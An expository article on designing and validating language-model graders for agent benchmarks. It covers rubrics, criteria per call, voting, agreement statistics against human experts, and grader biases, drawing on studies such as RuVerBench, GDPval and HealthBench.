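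Long records may also make grading less accurate. Of the 18 models, all but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored lower on the coding records than on the reports, and that model scored close to chance on both. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the records and to evidence scattered among failed attempts and repairs. Their explanation is plausible, but the two sets also have different kinds of criteria, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

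For most professional work, it is probably best to show the grader only the files, as a client would see them, and to add the record of the agent's actions for criteria about how the agent worked. PaperBench chooses the evidence for each criterion in a similar way.

### Graders that open the files

RuVerBench's graders receive everything as text. Text alone is not enough to grade a floor plan, and it can be misleading even for a spreadsheet, because a typed number looks the same as one calculated by a formula.

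One solution is to make the grader an agent too. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 tasks in which an agent builds a complete financial model, such as a forecast of a company's accounts or the valuation for a takeover. Human experts who did ten of these tasks needed 18.3 hours on average, and grading took people more than two and a half hours per task. The model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in the same scaffold as the tested agents but cannot control the mouse and screen. It has one tool for reading and analysing Excel files and another for searching company filings published by the US securities regulator.

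With these tools, a grader can check a revenue forecast by opening the workbook, finding the cell and seeing whether it contains a formula. It can then trace the formula back to the growth assumption and last year's revenue, and look up that revenue in the company's annual report. Checking for a formula is especially important because the agents often typed in fixed values where the client needed formulas. Such a workbook looks complete, but its results don't change when the client changes an assumption.

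A grader's tools also limit what it can judge. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader for GDPval to compare two deliverables as an expert would. It could not grade 12 of the 220 public tasks because of limits that included no internet access, missing fonts and trouble with sound. A missing font can make text run off a page that looks fine on the client's screen. On the tasks it could grade, the grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

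If the grader can't inspect a task's output, excluding the task is better than grading it anyway, but it changes what the benchmark measures. If the excluded tasks are mostly audio work, an agent's score no longer reflects how well it handles audio. A designer can find unreadable file types early by giving the grader one sample of each type and asking it to describe the contents. It also helps to let the grader answer "could not inspect" as well as "met" or "not met". Otherwise a missing font or a crashed program in the grader's setup can lower the agent's score.

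A grader may also return a reply with no readable verdict. When automatic correction didn't fix this in RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues assigned a random verdict and counted it. This is reasonable in a test of graders, where an unreadable reply is a failure. In a benchmark of agents, a random verdict would only add noise, so the designer should call the grader again.

A grader that opens files also needs protection from them. RuVerBench's human annotators were told not to run commands, follow instructions or open links that appeared in the material. A grader that has to run a program to judge it can't fully follow that rule, so it should work on a copy of the deliverable, on an isolated machine that holds nothing of value.

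### What to put in the instructions

The rubric is the most important part of the instructions. When Krumdick and colleagues ran their grader without one, it gave each workbook a single score from 0 to 100, using a short scale written by someone with no financial expertise. With the experts' rubric, it worked through the relevant sections one category at a time. The correlation with human grades rose from 0.204 to 0.627, so the model's scores accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ones instead of 4%.

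One version asked for a single overall impression and the other graded category by category, so some of the improvement may come from dividing the work rather than from the rubric. Even with the rubric, the grader was too generous. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks, while people gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. These averages cover different sets of tasks, but the grader also tended to score the same workbooks higher than people did.

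*Xpertbench* adds a worked example to the grader's instructions. For each task, experts grade an answer by GPT-5 without knowing which model wrote it. They give a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion and explain each one, and senior experts check the result. The grader receives the task, the rubric and this graded answer before it judges a new answer. The example can show how much detail the experts expect before they consider a risk "discussed".

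With this method, the grader's rate of agreement with the experts was 52 percentage points higher than its rate of disagreement. If there were no ties, that means 76% agreement and 24% disagreement. ByteDance's team says that this is much better than grading without an example, but gives no figure for the comparison. The method requires experts to grade one answer for every task, which the team did for 245 of its 1,346 tasks. The grader may also copy the verdicts in the example when the new answer looks similar. A designer could test for this by swapping in an example with different verdicts.

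More elaborate instructions don't necessarily help. In their RAND report, Dev and colleagues compared five ways of setting up a grader that gives a mark on a scale:

1. The model gets the whole rubric in one call and returns a mark.
2. A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with a role for the grader and examples of difficult cases.
3. The grader checks each item on a list in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
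4. A model divides the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program looks for the weights that work best.
5. A program called DSPy searches for the wording of the prompt that gives the smallest errors.

Methods 4 and 5 learn from graded examples. To avoid using up scarce expert grades, the researchers had one model write answers of a given quality and another confirm the grade.

They tested the methods with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on four sets of work that experts had already graded: school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, replies to harmful requests, and records of agents ordering DNA through a supplier's software. They measured the average difference between the model's and the experts' marks, as a share of the grading scale.

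Using the plain rubric in a single call worked best overall. On the DNA records, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 3.8% with this method, or less than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6. Its error was 13.3% with the rewritten rubric and 18.8% with DSPy. On the replies to harmful requests, rewriting the rubric raised its error from 9.8% to 43.6%.

Dev and colleagues suspect that the rewriting added noise and that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. Some prompts may also have been broken. With DSPy, four of the five models had exactly the same average error on the DNA records, which is unlikely unless they gave nearly the same marks. Before using an optimised prompt, a designer should at least check that the grader still marks good and bad work differently.

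With the plain rubric, GPT-4.1 also graded about as well as people without special training, or better. On the essays, its error was about three percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On the biology answers, its lead over three research assistants with little background in biology was too small to rule out chance.

These results come from old models that did not reason at length before answering. They are a good reason to start with a plain rubric and keep a more complicated method only if it does better on real, expert-graded work, but they provide little evidence about how much a current model could gain from a longer prompt.

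### How strict to be

A designer might expect a strict prompt to correct a lenient grader. Peng and colleagues tested this on a fifth of RuVerBench with six models. Their strict prompt tells the grader to answer "no" if the evidence is implicit, ambiguous or partial. Their flexible prompt tells it to accept different wording as long as the meaning is the same. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with the standard prompt:

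| Grader | Strict, reports | Strict, code | Flexible, reports | Flexible, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 | +1.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 | +2.4 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 | −2.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 | −0.7 | −5.2 |

The strict prompt helped the two weakest coding graders a lot and hurt the strongest, Kimi K2.6, almost as much. One explanation is that strictness makes graders wrongly accept less work but wrongly reject more. This would help a grader that accepts too much partial evidence, but would lead one that already rejects doubtful cases to apply made-up requirements.

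Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The evidence is thin, since Kimi lost more than GPT-OSS-120B gained. The sample is also small, at about 169 items, a fifth of the coding set. If the share of unmet criteria is the same as in the full set, only about 29 of the items are unmet, or seven per category. Changing one verdict among those seven would move the overall score by nearly two points.

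The table is still a good reason to test a prompt borrowed from another benchmark before using it. The same sentence about strictness raised one grader's result by almost 12 points and lowered another's by nine.

### How many criteria per call

Checking criteria one at a time uses many tokens because the grader has to read the whole output for each criterion. Grading a 49,400-token coding record against a rubric with 30 criteria this way takes about 1.5 million tokens. Checking five criteria per call reduces this to about 300,000.

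For research reports, grading several criteria per call reduces accuracy only a little. With four criteria per call, five of the six models lost between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.8. With three per call, some models lost more, up to 6.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the effect doesn't grow steadily with the number of criteria.

For coding records, the losses are severe:

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
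|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

On the full set, with one criterion per call, these models scored between 80.8 and 84.3. A loss of 30 points would leave them close to guessing. The sample is as small as before, but chance is unlikely to explain drops this large in all three models. Peng and colleagues attribute the drops to the need to make several decisions about evidence scattered through one long text.

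The RAND study seems to contradict this, because its best method put the whole rubric into one call. Its biology questions allow a direct comparison, since each has a list of between one and 22 items that a good answer should contain. The figures are average errors, so lower is better:

| Grader | Whole list in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
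| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

The two larger models did slightly better with the whole list, while the three smaller ones did slightly better with single items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying several criteria at once, but they warn that the differences may be due to chance.

Text length explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. An answer to a biology question is far shorter than a coding record, but the DNA records can also run to tens of thousands of tokens, and one call still gave smaller errors there than separate calls. Those records needed only a single mark for how far the agent had got, though, while a call in RuVerBench has to return several unrelated verdicts. Errors in separate verdicts can also cancel out in a total mark, which is what RAND measured,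 but they don't cancel out in balanced accuracy.

For long records, one criterion per call is the safe choice. Putting the record first in the prompt and the criterion last may make the repeated calls cheaper, because many AI companies charge less for text they have just processed. For short deliverables, a designer can try three or four criteria per call and compare the verdicts with those from single-criterion calls on a sample.

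### How many votes

A model may give different verdicts when it judges the same criterion twice. The designer can therefore ask several times and take the majority. If each verdict is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

For a grader that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. With five votes it rises to 94%. If a grader is usually wrong about a criterion, however, voting makes things worse:

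| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |

Whether repeated voting improves accuracy therefore depends on where the errors come from. If a grader always judges four out of five criteria correctly and always misjudges the fifth, its accuracy stays at 80% no matter how many votes are combined.

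Real graders are closer to this second case. On Peng and colleagues' coding records, three votes improved the six models by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Five votes improved them by at most 4.3 points, and more than five changed little. On research reports, five votes improved them by at most 1.1 points. Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes.

GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points from three votes on the coding records but lost 3.6 points from nine. Over nine runs, it was usually right on about 80% of the criteria and usually wrong on the rest. Voting removed occasional errors on the criteria it usually got right, but it also removed lucky correct verdicts on the others, where a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five was right only 4.4% of the time.

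A grader's consistency is a poor sign of its accuracy. When Peng and colleagues repeated the coding test with the same settings, the models' overall scores typically varied by about one point or less, although many of the verdicts were wrong. Voting over repeated calls helps only if the grader's verdicts vary. Dev and colleagues set their models' *temperature*, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero so that others could repeat the grading. At that setting, extra votes would nearly always match the first one.

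Votes from different models may help more, because the leading graders make mostly different mistakes, although their errors coincide more often than they would by chance. Peng and colleagues found that, on reports, 16% of the errors that either of two graders made were shared. If two graders each got 8% of the verdicts wrong independently, only about 4% would be shared. With the same error rate and 16% shared, the two would disagree on about 12% of the criteria and both be wrong on about 2%. If a person settled every disagreement correctly, the error rate would fall from 8% to about 2%, and the person would check one in every eight or nine criteria. Peng and colleagues didn't test panels of different models, so a designer who wants to use one has to measure the benefit.

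## Testing the grader against human experts

Benchmark designers check how often a grader is right by having experts judge a sample of the same work and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. In recent tests, agreement ranged from about 66% to 93%. These rates can't be used to rank the graders, because the tests differ in the work they cover, how people labelled it and how researchers counted agreement.

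### Drawing the sample and labelling it

The sample used to test a grader should contain the same mix of tasks, agents and criteria as in actual use. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law in *LexRubric*. To test their grader, they drew 50 of the questions at random and collected answers from six models. Three legal experts then independently applied the rubric, which had about 19 criteria per question, to every answer.

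That comes to roughly 5,700 verdicts per expert, but they concern only 50 questions. Answers to the same question share facts and criteria, so a grader that misunderstands one of these is likely to misjudge several answers. A designer should therefore estimate the margin of error by resampling whole questions rather than single verdicts. The experts also may not have read every answer closely, given their pay. Chen and colleagues paid each expert about $1.50 per question, or for some 114 verdicts, compared with at least $44 for writing a reference answer and rubric.

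A random sample is inefficient when one verdict is rare. If agents meet 90% of the criteria, 60 random verdicts include about six unmet criteria, too few to show whether the grader detects faults. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by sampling according to the grader's own verdicts. Its agents do hospital paperwork, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, in simulated patient records, insurer websites and a fax system. Programs check 1,177 of the 1,698 subtasks, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which involve free text such as notes and appeal letters.

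Bedi and colleagues drew 60 subtasks from the work of one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, 30 that the grader had passed and 30 that it had failed. Two people reviewed each subtask without seeing the grader's verdict or reasoning. Of the 120 reviews, 112 (93.3%) matched the grader's verdict. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 56 of the 60 subtasks, also 93.3%.

The grader failed half of the work in this sample, a much larger share than in the benchmark if most subtasks pass, so the agreement rate needs reweighting. The reviewers gave 64 passes in total, and the grader's verdicts count as 60 passes. In two of the eight mismatches, then, a reviewer must have failed work that the grader passed, and in the other six a reviewer must have passed work that it failed. The reviewers therefore confirmed 58 of 60 passes (96.7%) and 54 of 60 failures (90%). If the grader passes 90% of the subtasks it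 judges, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 96.7% + 0.1 × 90%, or 96%.

Bedi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 97.1% for the original figure. The interval treats the 120 reviews as independent, but they cover only 60 subtasks, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The sample also comes from a single agent, so it can't show whether the grader detects other agents' mistakes.

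Experts should label the work *blind*, without knowing the grader's verdict, each other's verdicts or which agent did the work. The human check in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) was not blind. The benchmark tests model graders on plans in which an agent decides which software tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. It judges the graders against the scores of a program that compares each plan with a reference plan. To check the program, reviewers looked at 120 difficult cases, one person per case, and agreed with 92.7% of its scores. But they saw the scores first and only had to say whether they agreed. Accepting a score takes less effort than working one out, so blind labels would probably have matched the program's scores less often.

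Even so, the reviewers accepted only 82.5% of the program's scores for the inputs to the tools, mainly because it penalised extra inputs that the tools allow. The ranking of the graders also changed when Verma and colleagues compared them with the human verdicts instead of the program. QwQ-32B fell from first place to fourth.

A designer who has used a sample to improve the grader's prompt needs a new sample for the final test. Otherwise the agreement rate partly measures how well the prompt fits those examples.

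### Agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the expert agree. If the expert marks 90% of the criteria as met, a grader that always answers "met" reaches 90% agreement without looking at the work.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The value of *p*ₑ is the product of the two judges' rates of "met" verdicts plus the product of their rates of "not met" verdicts. In the example, the grader's rate of "met" verdicts is 100% and the expert's is 90%, so *p*ₑ is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Raw agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

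The following invented graders each judge 100 criteria, of which 90 are met. All three have the same raw agreement:

| Grader | Right on the 90 met | Right on the 10 unmet | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 50% |
| Notices few faults | 88 | 2 | 90% | 0.24 | 59% |
| Notices most faults | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0.59 | 90% |

Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on how common each verdict is. The last grader in the table correctly grades 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones. If half the criteria were met instead of 90%, its kappa would be 0.80 rather than 0.59, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 90%. So a kappa from a benchmark that nearly every agent passes isn't directly comparable with one from a benchmark that half of them fail.

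HealthAdminBench shows the same effect. In the balanced sample, the kappa calculated from the counts is about 0.87. Reweighting the sample to 90% passes raises raw agreement from 93% to 96% but lowers kappa to about 0.80.

Verma and colleagues report a larger gap between raw agreement and kappa when they compare their graders with each other. When graders could see the reference plan, pairs of them gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time on average, and kappa was 0.42. Without the plan, raw agreement rose to 92.6%, but kappa rose only to 0.56. The prompt without a reference tells graders to give full marks by default, so they agree largely because they all follow that instruction. Someone who looked only at the raw rates might conclude that graders are more reliable without a reference.

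Kappa and accuracy don't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had graders decide whether certain features of web pages worked, in 502 test cases. GPT-4.1, which read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the pages, were both right 75.1% of the time. But GPT-4.1 recognised 90% of the working features, and 28% of the features it accepted didn't work. UI-TARS-1.5 recognised only 70%, partly because it failed to operate some pages correctly, but just 18% of the features it accepted were faulty. The same agents would therefore score higher on a benchmark graded by GPT-4.1 than on one graded by UI-TARS-1.5. A validation report should include the counts for all four combinations of the expert's verdict (met or unmet) and the grader's.

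### Agreement when a tie is possible

A pairwise comparison has three possible verdicts, and a tie is closer to either winner than the winners are to each other. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues therefore give half credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner. They score a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0. If *H* is the expert's score and *A* the automated grader's, agreement on one deliverable is

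1 − |*H* − *A*|.

If the expert prefers the model's work, the grader scores 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for calling a tie, and 0 for preferring the professional's work. By this measure, the grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7% over three runs, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader that tosses a coin between the two deliverables would score 50%. A grader that always preferred the professional's work could score higher, since its agreement would equal 1 minus the average of *H*. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so this grader would score at least 52.4% on Claude's work. On a model that won 10% of the time and never tied, it would score 90%. Patwardhan and colleagues did find agreement highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's.

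They chose not to report kappa because their verdicts are ordered scores rather than separate categories. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores. It uses the same formula, with partial credit for near misses in both *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ, and would show how much of the 65.7% exceeds chance.

WebDevJudge counts a grader as agreeing with people only when its verdict exactly matches theirs. Its main test has 654 pairs of web pages that two models built for the same request, with a human verdict of first, second or tie for each pair. The best grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with 70.3% of these verdicts, and people agreed with 84.6%. Random guessing among the three verdicts would score 33%. GPT-4.1's score is therefore 56% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 31% for the GDPval grader. The raw agreement rates are much closer, at 70.3% and 65.7%.

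### Why the rates range from 66% to 93%

The table adds LexRubric, where the grader was Qwen3.6-27B, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's result for GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench. The measure, macro F1, averages separate scores for met and unmet criteria, so a grader that marks every criterion as met scores badly.

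| Benchmark | What one verdict covers | Grader and people | People among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two deliverables is better, half credit for near misses | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| WebDevJudge | Which of two web pages is better, exact matches only | 70.3% | 84.6% |
| HealthBench | One criterion for a medical answer | 0.71 (macro F1) | About the same |
| LexRubric | One criterion for a legal answer | 79.4% (kappa 0.59) | Not reported |
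| HealthAdminBench | One subtask in hospital paperwork | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The agreement rate is highest for the narrowest question. In one HealthAdminBench task, the agent has to write a note saying that a patient's evaluation has expired and that an order for a feeding pump is on hold. A reviewer can check the note almost at a glance. An expert in GDPval spends over an hour on a comparison and has to decide, for example, whether a better layout makes up for a wrong figure. Two careful experts can agree on every fault in both deliverables and still prefer different ones.

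A grader's accuracy also depends on the evidence it sees. A note can be judged by reading it, but a web page has to be run, because a button may do nothing even though its code looks right. Very long text is also harder to grade, and graders in RuVerBench did worse on long coding records than on reports. Even with all the evidence, a grader can take a criterion too literally. In one WebDevJudge example, a page needed a row for rating a "Demonstration" but had one for rating a "Presentation". People followed the instructions to accept equivalent features, but the graders rejected the page.

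Vague requests also lower agreement. Verma and colleagues rewrote each request in AgentJudgeBench to be less explicit while keeping the reference plan the same. When GPT-5.4 could not see that plan, it matched the program's scores about 91% of the time on the clearest requests and 80% on the vaguest, with the same half credit as in GDPval. For the vaguest requests, the paper's results range from 69.0% to 84.6%, which is wider than the 77% to 82% that Verma and colleagues say all six graders converge on, whatever their size. Most of this variation comes from the agents that wrote the plans. Average agreement was 70.6% for the weakest agent's plans and 84.3% for those of Llama-3.3-70B, while different graders of the same agent's plans differed by at most 4.3 points. Making the requests clearer may therefore improve agreement more than replacing the grader.

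The models differ in age too. GDPval and WebDevJudge tested graders from 2025, while HealthAdminBench tested a much newer one. Current models would probably raise the two lowest rates, but we can't tell from these tests by how much.

### Whether agreement among experts is a ceiling

A grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, though designers often treat the agreement between experts as the best a grader can achieve. By that standard, the GDPval grader is five points short and the HealthAdminBench grader is perfect.

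Suppose every comparison has one right answer, there are no ties, and each expert finds the answer with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If two experts agree 70.8% of the time, as in GDPval, *q* is about 82%. A grader that was always right would therefore agree with a single expert about 82% of the time, above the supposed ceiling of 70.8%.

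The same reasoning gives an estimate of the real grader's accuracy. If it is right with probability *g*, its agreement with one expert is

*g* × *q* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *q*).

If agreement is 65.7%, *g* is about 74%. The five-point gap in agreement corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy, because the experts' own mistakes hide part of the difference. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, so a designer who replaces three experts with one grader would lose about 18 points of accuracy, far more than the five-point gap in the published figures.

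These numbers are only illustrative. GDPval allows ties, and experts from the same profession may share blind spots, which would make them right less often than their agreement implies. Some comparisons may have no right answer.

If at least three experts judge each deliverable, a designer can test more directly whether the grader could take an expert's place. The designer sets aside one expert, then compares both that expert's verdicts and the grader's with those of the remaining experts. Repeating this for every expert shows whether the grader agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other. The test wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the experts make.

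### What disagreement among experts says about the task

HealthBench has enough data to test whether frequent disagreement among experts comes from careless or unusually strict ones. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Much of the 77.5% agreement could have arisen by chance, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who each randomly marked 77% of criteria as met would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36. In LexRubric, kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.59, although raw agreement was only two points higher.

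Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians who stood out most, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so recruiting stricter or more lenient physicians would have changed little. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variation. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, how individual physicians responded to it, and plain inconsistency.

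Missing context and ambiguous wording also caused disagreement, and they were easier to fix. A separate group of physicians had marked the conversations with these problems, and the odds of disagreement in them were 2.55 times as high. Real medical uncertainty, where even a complete description would leave the answer open, had no measurable effect. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open question well, but they agree less when they have to guess the patient's situation. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better descriptions would leave most of it in place.

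In WebDevJudge, a rubric made a much larger difference. Without one, two annotators agreed on 65% of 100 pairs. With a human-written rubric, agreement on 50 pairs was 92%, and with a model-written rubric it was 90%. Most of the disagreement without a rubric was about when two pages were close enough to call a tie. With ties excluded, the annotators agreed 91.3% of the time without a rubric and 95.5% with one.

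Higher agreement doesn't prove that the labels are better. Two people using the same checklist can agree even if it leaves out what users care about. Li and colleagues also found that when the model graders compared two pages, they did about as well when asked directly which was better as when given guidance.

When experts disagree, the designer should ask them for their reasons before settling on a label. If one of them overlooked something, a third expert can correct the verdict. If they read the criterion differently, the designer should rewrite it and have new experts test it on new deliverables. If the brief leaves out a fact needed to reach a verdict, the task is incomplete. Sometimes the experts understand everything the same way and still want different things. The label should then be the share of experts who would accept the work, because forcing agreement would hide the disagreement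 from anyone who later uses the labels to test a grader.

### From single verdicts to the task score

An agreement rate for single criteria can give too favourable a picture of the task score. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the share of perfect deliverables that pass falls quickly as the number of criteria grows, even if the grader's errors are independent:

| Criteria that the model judges | Perfect work that passes at 95% accuracy | At 99% accuracy |
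|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |

With 20 criteria, the grader would have to be right 99.5% of the time for 90% of perfect deliverables to pass.

Errors in the agent's favour don't balance this out. A deliverable that misses one of 20 criteria passes only if the grader overlooks that fault and judges the other 19 correctly. If the grader is 95% accurate on both met and unmet criteria, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 2%. An agent that really completes 40% of the tasks would therefore score about 15%.

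Partial credit is much less sensitive to grading errors. With the same grader, a perfect deliverable scores 95% on average, and one that meets 80% of equally weighted criteria scores 77%.

HealthAdminBench requires an agent to complete every subtask, but programs check most of them. An average task has between 12 and 13 subtasks, of which the model judges about four, so the first row of the table applies. Using programs wherever possible may improve the accuracy of an all-or-nothing score more than a slightly better grader would.

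Real grading errors are seldom independent, and their pattern affects how much perfect work passes. If the errors are concentrated in a few deliverables, for example because the grader can't open certain files, up to 95% of perfect work could still pass. If the grader always marks the same 5% of criteria as unmet, and these are scattered at random, about 64% of tasks with 20 criteria contain at least one of them. No agent could pass those tasks, even with perfect work, and running the grader again wouldn't help.

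A sample of single criteria from many tasks can't distinguish these patterns. The designer should therefore also have experts judge all the criteria for some complete deliverables, then check how often the grader and the experts reach the same result for the whole task.

### Which people a grader can replace

In their RAND report, Dev and colleagues present model graders as a way to replace non-experts in large-scale grading, since GPT-4.1 graded about as well as non-experts or better. Many benchmark teams can't afford experts for every run, so non-experts are their realistic alternative.

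Patwardhan and colleagues are more cautious about their grader for GDPval. They do not consider it "a full substitute" for human experts and still recommend comparison by experts.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different people and different work. The RAND graders compared text with a scale or a list of expected points, while the GDPval grader chose between complete deliverables in many file formats. A grader can do better than an untrained reader and still miss what an accountant would notice in a spreadsheet. Neither result supports replacing experts in general, and the 93.3% from HealthAdminBench doesn't either, because it comes from a small sample of narrow questions.

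A less accurate grader may be good enough if the score only has to rank models. In LexRubric, the grader put pairs of models in the same order as the experts 90% of the time, although it agreed with them on only 79.4% of individual verdicts. The experts compared only six models, so the 90% figure is based on 15 pairs.

Absolute scores are less dependable than rankings. When Chen and colleagues had three other models grade all 18 models in their benchmark, at least 98.7% of pairs stayed in the same order, but the scores changed a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 got 59.5% from the main grader and 46.6% from Kimi K2.6. A company that requires a score of 50% before it uses a model would accept DeepSeek-R1 with the first grader and reject it with the second. For such a decision, experts need to check the scores as well as the ranking.

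They also need to repeat the check as agents improve, because a grader tested only on last year's agents may be too lenient with current ones. This happened with the Center for AI Safety's grader for the Remote Labor Index. Each validation sample should include deliverables from the newest agents, especially deliverables that experts find hard to tell from a professional's.

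## Systematic errors of model graders and how to correct a score for them

A model grader can misjudge many deliverables and still produce an accurate benchmark score if its errors cancel out. Suppose it gives marks from 0 to 100 and is typically 10 points too high or too low, at random. Over 240 tasks, the error in the average mark shrinks to about 10/√240, or 0.6 points. But if the grader is always 10 points too generous, the average will be 10 points too high no matter how many tasks it grades. Statisticians call this kind of error *bias*.

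With yes-or-no verdicts, even random mistakes can bias the score. Suppose an agent completes 10% of its tasks and the grader gets a random 5% of verdicts wrong. Failures are nine times as common as successes, so the grader wrongly accepts 4.5% of all deliverables and wrongly rejects only 0.5%. The agent's score rises from 10% to 14%. Adding tasks makes the score more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

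*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, confirmed that repeated votes don't remove a bias either. To find a bias, a designer needs human verdicts, or a test that changes something irrelevant about a deliverable and checks whether the grade changes.

### Order of presentation

A grader that compares two deliverables may favour one because of its place in the prompt. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models tended to prefer the later options in a list. Evaluators can test for this bias by grading every pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes.

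For example, suppose an agent and a professional each clearly win 35 of 100 comparisons, and the grader picks whichever deliverable comes first in the other 30. The agent's win rate is 65% if its work always comes first and 35% if it always comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, and so does counting the 30 comparisons whose result changes with the order as ties worth half a point.

Grading each pair in both orders doubles the cost. A cheaper method is to grade each pair once, in random order. This still gives 50% on average, but the random order decides the verdicts on the 30 close pairs, which adds a standard error of about 2.7 points. The designer also can't tell which verdicts depended on the order. With both orders, the designer can identify the 30 reversed pairs and send them to human experts.

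### Length, layout and polish

Li, Zhao and colleagues also cite studies in which graders favoured longer answers and valued fluent style over accuracy. This is hard to confirm from ordinary benchmark results, because a longer report may actually be better. Testing for these biases requires two versions of the same work that differ only in length or layout.

Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness, free software from RAND that tests model graders. One model rewrites answers whose grades are known, and a second model checks whether each rewrite has the intended effect. A person can correct or reject each rewrite. The software then counts how often a grader gives the expected verdict.

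They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on school essays with marks from 1 to 6, and on two sets of replies to harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows the average share of expected verdicts across the four graders:

| What changed | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, graded repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indents (three tests) | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% | 61.7%, 55.0%, 50.0% | 72.5%, 82.5%, 80.0% |
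| Wording | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer, same content | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter, same content | 47.5% | Not reported | 72.5% |
| Meaning, so that the verdict should change | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout do more harm than changes in wording, but only their HarmBench results clearly support this, and each test used only about ten answers. On the essays, the graders gave the expected mark to only 37.5% of unchanged texts (first row), so a rate of 35% or 40% after a change in layout is weak evidence about the effect of layout. On FORTRESS, a change in wording did much more harm than any change in layout.

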